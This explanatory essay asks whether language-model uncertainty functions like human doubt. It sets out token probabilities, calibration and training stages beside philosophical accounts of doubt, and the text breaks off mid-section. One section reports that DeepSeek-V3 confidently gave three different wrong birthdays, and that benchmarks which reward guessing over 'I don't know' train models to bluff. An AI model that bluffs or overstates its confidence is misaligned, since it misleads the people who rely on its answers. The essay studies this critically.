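# Whether uncertainty in language models works like doubt

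## How language models produce probabilities, and what a functional analogy is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. For any passage, it computes how probable each possible next word is, and chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude compose their replies by picking one word after another from those probabilities. The model does this in the same way when it lacks the fact that a question asks for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

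A person who had never met Kalai would probably hesitate and then admit they didn't know. None of the three replies shows hesitation, but they give different dates, which suggests that no single date had most of the probability. Does this, or any other, kind of uncertainty in a language model play the role that doubt plays in a person? And does it matter that human doubt depends on the biochemistry of a living brain, while a model's uncertainty is arithmetic on a chip?

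### From text to probabilities

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It sometimes splits words in odd places, so "DEEPSEEK" may become D, EEP, SEE and K. The program then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into every vector, weighted by relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network link "it" to "class". After the last layer, the network produces one score for every token in its vocabulary.

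These scores, known as logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that for a token with score z:

probability = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result.

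Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed, and is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The toy distribution has an entropy of about 1.2 bits, compared with 1.58 for an even three-way split.

The program still has to choose a token. Usually it draws one at random according to the probabilities, so A comes up about two times in three. It then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, so it returns identical text whenever the context is identical (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-V3 would have given the same wrong birthday three times,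 and we would not have seen the disagreement that revealed its uncertainty.

Between these two methods lies a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
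| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

Changing the temperature alters neither the ranking of the tokens nor the scores that the network computed. The user, or the company that operates the service, normally sets the temperature, which makes it harder to infer a model's confidence from its behaviour. If someone asks a question twenty times and counts how often the answers agree, the result depends partly on the network and partly on the temperature setting. Millière and Buckner report this objection from the philosophers Keeling and Street.

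### What the spread can mean

High entropy need not reflect ignorance. Jurafsky and Martin show a simplified distribution for the word after "So long and thanks for", with 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The probability is spread out because English allows several continuations. The same thing happens with facts. A model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or "It's Paris", which make the same claim but start with different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by sampling fifty complete answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

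Even when answers differ in meaning, the spread among them can have two sources. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance in the world, as with a coin toss, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more information could fix. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A reader who knows no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance, as with a coin toss, but a dictionary would give the answer. A single probability distribution can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, because it looks the same in both cases.

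A model's confidence, whatever its source, is useful only if it tracks accuracy. This match is called calibration. If a model answers 100 trivia questions and assigns 70% probability to its chosen answer each time, it is well calibrated at that level if about 70 of the answers are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Full calibration requires this match at every level of confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it doesn't apply to a single answer on its own.

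A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. One who has learned only that it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance every morning and be right about the frequency. Similarly, a model that gave each of the 365 possible birthdays an equal chance would be perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from that distribution would be wrong with probability 364 in 365. Kalai and colleagues generalize this to arbitrary facts, meaning those with no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

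### What training makes the probabilities match

Developers usually train a chat model in stages, which push its probabilities towards different targets. In pretraining, the network sees enormous amounts of text and predicts each next token. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. In the toy example, the penalty is about 0.6 bits if the next token was A and about 3.5 bits if it was C. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average penalty. The result is a base model, whose probabilities have been pushed towards the frequencies of text. Whether matching text amounts to judging the world is a separate dispute.

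Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why this training should produce calibration, even though calibration is not an explicit goal. If a model is 70% confident but only 60% accurate on some group of questions, moving a little probability away from the answers it rates most likely on those questions would lower the loss. They prove that no adjustment of this kind can lower the loss if and only if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. They assume that real pretraining finds these easy improvements, which they argue is plausible and support with partial proofs.

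Their argument bears on self-knowledge because, to make the adjustment, the network must be able to predict from the question alone, before producing the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to make that prediction. Models for which the prediction was easier to learn were better calibrated. Across more than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Base models that first reasoned through a maths problem step by step were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

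Next, in instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same loss on a curated set of requests and good responses. The probabilities now have to match how a helpful assistant would reply, but the loss still favors calibrated probabilities.

Reinforcement learning removes that reason. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic graders score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. This objective doesn't require the probabilities to match any frequency. If a correct answer earns one point and both a mistake and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives some. They argue that developers who optimise for such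 tests train their models to bluff, which would partly explain the three birthdays.

The measurements mostly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one with a further round of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first two were better calibrated, while the preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated. One family of small models is thin evidence, but the comparison does separate the training stages. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning hurts calibration too, even where accuracy improves.

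The chat format may cause part of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so their results could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that such models are much more confident in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own output than when the user supplied the same answer. Confidence that depends on who appears to have written an answer does not measure only the evidence for it.

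### Role and material

The question of whether any of these quantities functions as doubt draws on functionalism, a doctrine in the philosophy of mind. Functionalism holds that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a doubt because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue.

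The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple role for pain. Bodily injury tends to cause it. It tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and the desire to be rid of the state, and it leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents this. Suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, plays that role. Human pain then physically consists of C-fibre firing, but a Martian with silicon in place of nerves could also be in pain if something in it played the same role. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. The rival identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in the Martian.

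In functionalism, a mental state's role includes its effects on other states inside the system as well as on behaviour. Behaviour alone is not enough to identify pain, for example, because people can fake it or hide it. Likewise, a model that has learned to write "I'm not sure" does not necessarily have a state that works like doubt. The phrase might have another cause, such as a habit of politeness picked up in training.

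Functionalists disagree about how much the role includes. Some define it by common sense, others by experimental psychology. By common sense, doubt might require little more than an open question and some reluctance to commit. A definition based on experiments could include changes in arousal, attention and learning speed, which would make it harder for a system without a body to qualify. Biochemistry can therefore matter even to a functionalist, if the chemistry turns out to do something that belongs in the role and that nothing in the model does.

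A functional analogy is a similarity in role. It can be partial, and it is a weaker claim than saying that two systems are in the same mental state. For example, when a robot arm with a strain sensor is overloaded, the sensor trips, the arm pulls back, and the controller records a fault. The cause and the withdrawal resemble those of pain, but nothing in the arm corresponds to anxiety or to wanting the state to stop. It is then more useful to ask which parts of pain's role are present than to ask whether the arm is in pain. People who reject functionalism can ask this too, since they may accept that something in a model does much of what doubt does and still deny that the model doubts.

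### Carrying, using, feeling

People often combine three claims about a model's uncertainty that need different evidence. The first is that the model contains information about how likely it is to be wrong, the second is that it uses that information, and the third is that it feels uncertain.

Millière and Buckner use a grammatical example to distinguish the information a network carries from the information it uses. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a network's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the network carries that information but might not use it. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see whether the output changes. In this example, when they erase the information about number and leave the rest alone, the network starts to choose the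 wrong verb form.

The same test applies to uncertainty. A probe that predicts which answers will be wrong shows that the model carries a signal, and so does a calibrated distribution. Use is harder to pin down, because every model uses its next-token distribution in the weak sense that a flatter one makes the program's random draws more varied. DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty about the birthday only made its wrong answers vary. To resemble doubt, the uncertainty would have to change what the model does next about the question, for example by making it look up the date or decline to give one.

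Neither implies feeling. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that a system with some limited form of agency need not be conscious. Some functionalists would say that a state that plays the whole role of doubt, including its feeling-like effects, is a felt doubt. Their opponents reply that a state could play even the complete role without any experience. Both sides would expect the same results from a probe or an erasure, so experiments of this kind cannot decide between them.

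## What doubt is

The word "doubt" covers several states of mind. In *Doubt*, an entry for a companion to epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge), Rosa distinguishes three. If Lena doubts that aliens exist, she at least leans towards thinking that they don't. If Shanti is in doubt about whether aliens exist, she is undecided. People who are starting to have doubts about a new policy have noticed reasons against it, though they may still think it is good.

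The same ignorance can produce the first two states. Someone who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday and hears a stranger guess 3 July should doubt that the guess is right, since there are 364 other dates. That person is also in doubt about which date is right.

Moon (2018), in *The Nature of Doubt and a New Puzzle about Belief*, treats doubting that something will happen and being in doubt about whether it will as different degrees of doubt. To doubt that Sally will arrive on time is to have a lot of doubt about it, and to be in doubt about whether she will is to have a moderate amount. Neither requires a reason, since Fred may doubt that Sally will be on time purely out of jealousy. Part of Moon's disagreement with other philosophers arises because Moon asks what it takes to have any doubt at all, while they ask what it takes to be undecided.

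### Less than full confidence

On the simplest account, a person has some doubt about a claim whenever they have a view on it but aren't fully confident, meaning their credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is below 1. Ordinary speech supports this, since a traveller would seem to contradict herself if she said she had no doubt that the train would come but wasn't completely confident that it would. If this account is right and a language model's probabilities count as confidence, then the model has some doubt, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1.

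Moon's objection starts from an ordinary day at work. A teacher walks into a classroom and, without reflecting, comes to believe that a chair is at an angle, that attendance is good and that the class clown is there. Three statements about this scene look true:

- A: The teacher holds these beliefs without any doubt.
- B: Anyone who has a view on a claim, but not the highest possible confidence in it, has some doubt about it.
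- C: The teacher does not have the highest possible confidence in these beliefs.

They can't all be true, since B and C together imply that the teacher has some doubt. Moon defends C by pointing out that if the teacher took the register and found the best attendance of the semester, she would become more confident that attendance was good. Her confidence therefore can't have been at the maximum before. A second argument for C is that giving a claim a probability of 1 means being willing to bet your life on it for a trivial reward, and few people would do that for a belief about a chair. Moon puts less weight on this argument because critics dispute that bets measure confidence accurately.

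For A, Moon asks what a little doubt would have been like. If the boy who looks like the class clown said, with a straight face, that he was the clown's twin brother from out of town, the teacher might then slightly doubt that the clown was there. That doubt would seem to be new, rather than an unconscious doubt that had been there all along.

So Moon gives up B, and with it the confidence account. The traveller still seems to contradict herself because anyone who says they aren't completely confident has stopped to think about it, and in doing so has come to believe that they might be wrong. On Moon's view, this belief distinguishes the traveller from the teacher.

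The argument depends heavily on whether readers share the intuition about the classroom. Moon reports that audiences disagreed about which of the three statements to drop. Some people kept all three by saying that "doubt" has two meanings, only one of which makes B true. Moon answers that the classroom is a counterexample to the claim that "doubt" has a meaning that makes B true, and that nobody has shown the word to be ambiguous in this way. This won't persuade someone who thinks the teacher has a tiny amount of doubt.

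### The belief that one might be wrong

In the first version of Moon's new account, a person has some doubt about a claim if and only if they believe that it might be false. "Might" here means possible as far as the person knows. Someone leaving the house who thinks the stove might be on goes back to check, while a housemate who can see the stove already knows whether it is.

This version needs a repair. Some philosophers accept that an evil demon might be deceiving them about having hands, and yet they have no doubt at all that they have hands. Moon therefore adds a second condition:

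A person has some doubt that p if and only if they believe it is possible that p is false and do not believe that this possibility is insignificant.

An improbable possibility can still be significant. People know that a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but they don't throw it away before the draw. Moon suggests that a possibility of error is significant when it is enough to prevent someone from knowing the claim. Most philosophers think the possibility of a deceiving demon doesn't prevent knowledge, but the possibility of being wrong about tomorrow's weather usually does. On this account, how much a person doubts a claim depends on how probable they believe the error to be. A fan who thinks a team is very likely to lose, for example, has a lot of doubt that it will win.

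One objection is that the definition is too demanding for simple minds. Moon partly accepts this and counts it as an advantage. A bee may have simple beliefs that guide its flight, but it seems wrong to say that it doubts. Moon (2018) reaches the same conclusion about ants in *Do Ants Doubt?*, written for general readers, while taking seriously the idea that an ant that stops at a Lego brick knows something is in its way. A chimpanzee that approaches a stranger tentatively may well believe that the stranger might not be a friend, and then it does have doubt. A small child who can think that mum might be home, but not that she is very likely to be, may have doubt without degrees of doubt. In such a child, the strength of the feeling varies instead.

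A different kind of case is harder for Moon's definition. Someone glances into the fridge, sees that there is no hummus and moves on, without ever having thought that there might be none. By the definition, this person doesn't doubt that there is hummus, although they disbelieve it outright. Moon says that the intuition here is unclear and accepts what the theory implies. This is a weakness, because doubting that something is so was supposed to be at least a leaning towards disbelief, and here the disbelief is complete.

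### Enough of the right dispositions

We could define doubt by its typical effects rather than by a single belief. A referee for Moon's paper listed hesitancy, inhibition, anxiety, curiosity, and an unwillingness to assert the claim or stake anything on it. A person might count as doubting when they have enough of these to a sufficient degree.

According to *Belief, Doubt, and Confidence* (Lee, 2014), a person believes something if they have enough of the dispositions that typically go with that belief, or if some representation in their mind does enough of the belief's usual work. No exact number counts as enough, so some cases are clearly belief, some clearly are not, and others are borderline. Lee develops a related account of doubt and extends it to confidence. Most theories of mind, including some forms of functionalism, can accept the account of belief. If doubt is similar, it should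 also have borderline cases, in which a system has a state that plays much of the functional role of doubt but the system neither clearly doubts nor clearly fails to doubt.

Moon objects that the dispositions count as doubt only when they have the right source. A child may be very unwilling to say that something is true because the child dislikes making assertions, and that is not doubt. The point is correct, but it works better against a definition by outward behaviour than against a functional one, which can exclude the child's reluctance because it has the wrong cause. Moon also replies that anyone who identifies doubt with the dispositions should probably say the same about the belief that an error is likely. Having the dispositions would then amount to having the belief, and the two accounts would agree about when someone has a high degree of doubt.

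### Suspended judgement

Philosophers usually recognise three attitudes to a claim: believing it, disbelieving it and suspending judgement about it. Guilielmo (2024), in *Doubt and suspension*, argues that being in doubt about a claim is the same as suspending judgement about it. In both states, a person has considered the question but neither believes nor disbelieves the claim. Guilielmo finds this view in much older writing, including a 1713 dialogue by George Berkeley in which a character explains doubting as suspense between two sides.

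Scholastic philosophers, in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, distinguished two kinds of doubt by their source. In negative doubt, a person is undecided because she has no evidence on either side. Guilielmo gives the example of Kate, who looks at a photograph of a crowd and has no idea whether it contains an odd or an even number of people. Positive doubt arises when a person has reasons for both answers and they balance. Edmund, walking down the Champs-Élysées, is in positive doubt when he can't tell whether the figure in a shop window is a man or a dummy. He could settle the matter by going closer or by waving.

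These two kinds of uncertainty match the two least controversial rules for suspending judgement, which say it is reasonable when there is no evidence either way and when the evidence is balanced. If an urn holds 100 red and white balls and you don't know how many are red, you may suspend judgement about the colour of the next ball. You may also do so if you know that exactly 50 are red. In machine-learning terms, the second case is aleatoric uncertainty, while the first also has an epistemic part that counting the balls would remove. You are in doubt about the next ball in both cases, so we can't tell from doubt alone which kind of uncertainty is behind it.

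Guilielmo concludes that the same rules govern both attitudes, and that it is simpler to recognise one attitude than two. He accepts that two different attitudes could follow the same rules, and claims only that it is plausible that they are the same attitude.

Doubt and suspended judgement seem to differ when the stakes are high. Someone may have good evidence that the bank will be open and still put off judging whether it will, because a mistake would have serious consequences. Guilielmo thinks this person is not in doubt, since they lean towards one answer and hold back for practical reasons. He argues that putting off a judgement is something a person does, while suspended judgement in his sense is a state of being undecided. On this view, such cases don't refute the claim that doubt is suspended judgement, but holding back is not enough to show that someone is in doubt.

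Rosa raises a further complication about whether doubt and belief exclude each other. A person may be in doubt about whether any English word fits the pattern "____mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one when asked about it. Some philosophers conclude that a mind holds its information in fragments, and that a person answering a question may draw on one fragment but not another. If so, a person can believe something in one fragment and be in doubt about it in another. Rosa still regards this combination as incoherent, meaning that a rational person would avoid it.

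### Questions without candidate answers

The accounts so far start from a claim that someone may believe or doubt. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, describes a case where the person has no such claim in mind. Maria, a young student, has learned that there are eight planets in the solar system but doesn't yet know any of them as planets. Her teacher asks which planet is the largest. Maria understands every word and knows that an answer would have the form "x is the largest planet in the solar system", but she has nothing to put in place of x. She has no concept of Mercury, for example, so she can't think that Mercury is the largest planet or give that thought any credence.

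Maria is uncertain about what the largest planet is, even though she has no list of planets to choose from. Rosa infers that some uncertainty is directed at a question and doesn't consist of attitudes to its possible answers. Entropy can't measure this kind of uncertainty, because without a list Maria has nothing to assign probabilities to.

Rosa thinks that being uncertain doesn't always consist in believing that you don't know the answer. Small children and animals can have questioning attitudes without being able to think about what they know. For example, a creature at the mouth of a cave can be uncertain whether a predator is inside while processing information only about the cave.

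Maria's case is a good argument that uncertainty need not involve candidate answers, but it is less clear that her state is doubt. Moon's definition requires a claim that might be false, and Rosa's own entry on doubt describes being in doubt as being undecided about whether a given proposition is true. Rosa's 2026 paper is about uncertainty as an attitude of the system itself, rather than a gap in its information, and this is broader than doubt. If doubt applies only to claims, Maria is uncertain without doubting, but if it also applies to questions, someone can be in doubt before having any idea what the answer might be.

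### Irritation, anxiety and inquiry

Edmund could end his doubt by walking up to the window, but the definition of suspended judgement doesn't require him to want to. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) considered this desire central to doubt. He described doubt as an irritation that starts inquiry, and inquiry as the effort to be rid of it. Guilielmo summarises Christopher Hookway's modern version, in which a person in real doubt anxiously sees their position as unsafe for forming a belief, and this shapes how they try to remove the doubt.

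The word "real" matters because people can also act as if they doubt. Rosa interprets René Descartes's method, in which he questioned even whether there was a fire in his fireplace, as simulating doubt. Simulated doubt is to doubt as supposing something for the sake of argument is to believing it. A person can do this without being troubled at all. On Peirce's view, they would be reasoning as if they doubted, without the irritation that drives real inquiry.

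Lilith Mace's thesis, *Function-first approach to doubt*, starts from the idea that the concept of doubt serves to signal when to begin inquiry. Mace argues that the concept can do this because doubt is a kind of anxiety about epistemic risk, which for Mace covers potential harm to what we know or believe. The most obvious such risk is believing something false.

Newton (2022), in *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk*, explains how this kind of anxiety could work. On this account, anxiety represents a bad event as a live possibility and feels unpleasant, and together these move the person to reduce the risk. Someone anxious about catching a virus feels tense at the thought of a crowded room, and so wears a mask or stays away. They need no separate desire to lower the risk. Newton's example of useful anxiety is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who stops operating when he becomes anxious about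 damaging healthy brain tissue. When the bad event is a false belief, the same mechanism would make a person look for more evidence or think again.

This account has an advantage over Moon's because it explains why doubt leads to checking. Someone who believes the stove might be on won't go back into the house unless they also care about a fire. But the account makes feeling part of doubt, which opponents of machine doubt can use. It also has trouble with doubts that nobody is currently feeling. Moon describes a theist who considers an argument against God's existence in the morning and begins to have some doubt, then thinks about other things for the rest of the day. She still seems to have the doubt, just as she still believes that 2 + 2 = 4. A defender of the anxiety account might say that she is merely disposed to become anxious again. Moon would resist this, because being disposed to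 doubt is different from doubting. Someone who has never questioned her faith may be disposed to doubt it if challenged, without having any doubt yet.

Feeling and doubt can also vary separately. In another of Moon's examples, a person has only a weak reason for doubt but still lies awake because the feeling is so intense. Moon separates the degree of a doubt, which depends on how likely the person believes an error to be, from the strength of the feeling that comes with it. If doubt were simply anxiety, there would be no such distinction, and it would be natural to say that this person doubts a great deal.

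### A capacity for detecting the risk of error

Mace and Simion (2024), in *What is reasonable doubt?*, also explain doubt by its function, but they define good doubt without mentioning anxiety. They take the function of the human cognitive system to be producing knowledge. In their sense, a capacity has the function of doing something if doing it benefited our ancestors and helps to explain why the capacity still exists. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, so a heart that pumps poorly is working badly. Doubt supports the production of knowledge. Like an immune system, it keeps out beliefs at risk of being false, but it can also be overactive and attack healthy beliefs.

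They distinguish two ways a doubt can be good. A doubt is accurate if its degree matches the actual risk of error. It is reasonable if it comes from a properly working capacity whose function is to encode that risk, and that capacity must take in the available evidence and respond to it.

Doubt can be accurate without being reasonable. In an example philosophers often use, Barney is driving through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. If he strongly doubted that it was a barn, his doubt would be accurate, since he could easily have been looking at a fake. But it would not be reasonable, because he has no idea that there are fakes around and his doubt would match the risk only by luck. Two biases that happened to cancel out could produce the same match.

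A juror in a real case, described in a 1976 book, showed the opposite fault. He insisted that someone might have planted a stolen garment in the defendant's bag. No evidence supported this, and even the defence had not suggested it, but he thought any physically possible alternative was enough for reasonable doubt. Mace and Simion reply that an alternative makes a doubt reasonable only if it is close to how things are, given the evidence.

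Mace and Simion follow the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in measuring risk by this closeness rather than by probability. Newton describes two cases that Pritchard uses to distinguish closeness from probability. One bomb will explode if a particular set of lottery numbers comes up. Another will explode if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, a hopeless football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. The odds against each explosion are fourteen million to one. Pritchard judges the first bomb riskier because only a few balls need to fall differently for it to explode. Newton argues that anxiety responds to the probability of a bad event, or to how much explanation the event would need, rather than to its closeness. If Pritchard is right about risk, a single number for the probability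 of an error would leave out part of what doubt should track. Mace and Simion say that little in their account depends on this choice and that readers may substitute another theory of risk.

Mace and Simion say that the harm a mistake would do doesn't make doubt a reasonable response to the evidence, because it doesn't make the mistake more likely. Suppose that the code to defuse a bomb is 25 times 90, and you correctly work it out in your head as 2,250. You are good at mental arithmetic, so your evidence suggests that you couldn't easily be wrong. That evidence is the same when lives depend on the answer, though you may then have good practical reason to entertain a doubt and reach for a calculator.

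Their account is more useful for evaluating doubts than for identifying them. They explain why the juror's doubt is a bad one, but say less about what makes it a doubt. They also use the verb "doubt" more loosely than Moon and Rosa do. On their view, a person with even a very small degree of doubt about a claim doubts it, just as gold with a trace of another metal is impure. A doctor with a tiny doubt about a vaccine's safety would therefore be telling the truth if he announced that he doubts it is safe, but he would mislead his patients.

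### The six marks of doubt

These accounts give us six features to look for, which we can call the marks of doubt. No account requires all six.

1. **Doubt is about a claim or question.** All the accounts require this. Moon and the confidence account need a claim, such as that Sally will arrive on time. Whether a question without candidate answers is enough depends on whether we count Maria's uncertainty as doubt.

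2. **It varies with the apparent chance of error.** On the confidence account this holds by definition, because doubt rises as confidence falls. Moon also ties the degree of doubt to how likely the person thinks an error is, but allows for a child whose doubt has no degrees. Mace and Simion treat a match with the risk as a standard for good doubt. The juror fails to meet that standard, and he still doubts.

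3. **It holds back belief, assertion or action.** Guilielmo requires that a person in doubt has no belief either way. Moon disagrees for small amounts of doubt, since Fred can believe that it will rain tomorrow and have a little doubt that it will. Beddor, in *Unsettled Belief*, gives Moon some indirect support by arguing that people commonly ascribe beliefs that are unsettled, against the view that believers take what they believe for granted. Reluctance to assert or act belongs among the dispositions that Moon's referee listed, but it can have other causes, as with the shy child.

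4. **It prompts checking and yields to evidence.** Peirce and Mace make the push to inquire essential. The confidence account and Moon's definition don't mention it, and Guilielmo says only that being in doubt may well be a questioning attitude. Rosa notes that someone can be uncertain about a question without being curious about it. Yielding to evidence is part of reasonable doubt for Mace and Simion, but stubborn doubts are still doubts.

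5. **The doubter can tell that they may be wrong.** This is the centre of Moon's account, which asks only for the thought that things might be otherwise. Some philosophers ask for more. Guilielmo cites Robert Flint, who held in 1903 that to doubt is to believe that there is not enough evidence for a firm decision, so a doubter must assess their own position. Rosa requires no such self-assessment for uncertainty, and the confidence account requires none for doubt.

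6. **It is felt.** Mace requires this, as does Hookway's version of Peirce. Moon denies it, because a doubt can be unconscious. The confidence account doesn't mention feeling, and Guilielmo leaves open whether doubt has a feeling that suspended judgement lacks.

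## The view that token probabilities are degrees of confidence

If a model's token probabilities are credences, then on the confidence account, giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 is enough for the model to have some doubt about the answer.

This view has a good deal in its favour. The probabilities are part of how the model works, not a label added by an observer. The model produces them for any claim phrased as a question. They come in degrees, as confidence does, and they affect behaviour, because a model that gives "yes" a higher probability answers yes more often. In base models, they also match how often the answers are correct fairly closely. For a functionalist, it doesn't matter that they come from arithmetic on a chip. The obvious obstacle is that a credence is about a claim, such as that Paris is in France, while softmax gives probabilities to tokens.

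### From tokens to claims

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a bridge that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They start from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, and look at how probable "yes" is as the next token. A model might agree in other words, such as "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more", so they add up the probabilities of all replies that express agreement. But it might also avoid the question by replying that an AI can't address such issues. Replies like that take up probability without telling us anything about p, so the sum for agreement would come out too low. They therefore compare agreement only with disagreement:

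credence in p = (probability of agreeing) / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

In practice, they suggest, it may be enough to count only "yes" and "no".

The formula leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" and "I doubt that p". Hofweber and colleagues think a rational speaker's expressions of certainty should match their credence. If those expressions helped to determine the credence, we could no longer check one against the other. The formula also assumes that the model isn't lying, since it measures only the belief that the model's answers reveal.

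Researchers often use a version of this method in which they state a claim, ask "True or false?", and take the probability of "True" as the credence. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Claim | "True" | "False" | Other replies | Credence by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Fincher directed *Fight Club* | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| David Fincher did not direct *Fight Club* | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

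The credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but here the raw probabilities of "True" sum to 0.84 and the credences from the formula sum to 1.20. Softmax doesn't prevent this, because it makes probabilities sum to 1 only within each row, and each row comes from a separate run of the network. It is also unclear how much the model doubts that Fincher directed the film, since the first question suggests a doubt of 0.2 and the second 0.4.

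### Why the credences should cohere

Hofweber and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a fault in the model's credences, not as proof that it has none. People, too, can hold beliefs that contradict each other. They call it a fault because of an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Joyce's argument can be illustrated with the Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy that squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. In the example, the credences of 0.80 and 0.40 score 0.20 if Fincher directed the film and 1.00 if he didn't. Credences of 0.70 and 0.30, which do sum to 1, score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate whichever claim is true. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

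The argument applies only to a system that aims at accuracy, and Hofweber and colleagues deny that base models do. They hold that a belief is correct only if it is true. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant isn't defective just because you aren't one, but believing it would be. In pretraining, the only standard for a network is how well it matches its text, and the text contradicts itself. A network that gave both a claim and its negation probabilities above 0.5 might be matching the text correctly. A base model is therefore arational rather than irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

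When people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness during further training, truth becomes part of what its internal states are for, and these states can then count as beliefs. Training on text that developers chose for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from ratings has a weak point, because raters reward what they believe to be true, whether or not it is.

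Recent tests suggest that models' probabilities are partly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' probabilities for individual claims with their conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given another). At most 0.21% of the measured pairs were exactly coherent, but even the smallest discrepancy counted as a failure, and most of the probabilities needed only modest adjustment to become coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability, which requires, for example, that the chance of rain equal the average of its chances under each possible weather pattern, weighted by how likely each pattern is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Persistent incoherence was concentrated on particular questions and was a sign that the model's judgement was wrong.

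The cause of the incoherence is unclear. A model trained first on contradictory text and then on ratings for truthfulness is subject to two standards. Hofweber and colleagues point out that its contradictions may show that it met the standard of matching its text or that it failed the standard of truthfulness. In a companion study, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. They think this result largely supports the idea that rational norms have an effect, but a model that only reproduced the statistics of its text would produce the same result.

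### Three ways to measure a model's credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more cautious. They describe three ways researchers measure how confident a model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it answers Fincher, or ask whether the claim is true and read off the probability it assigns to "True".

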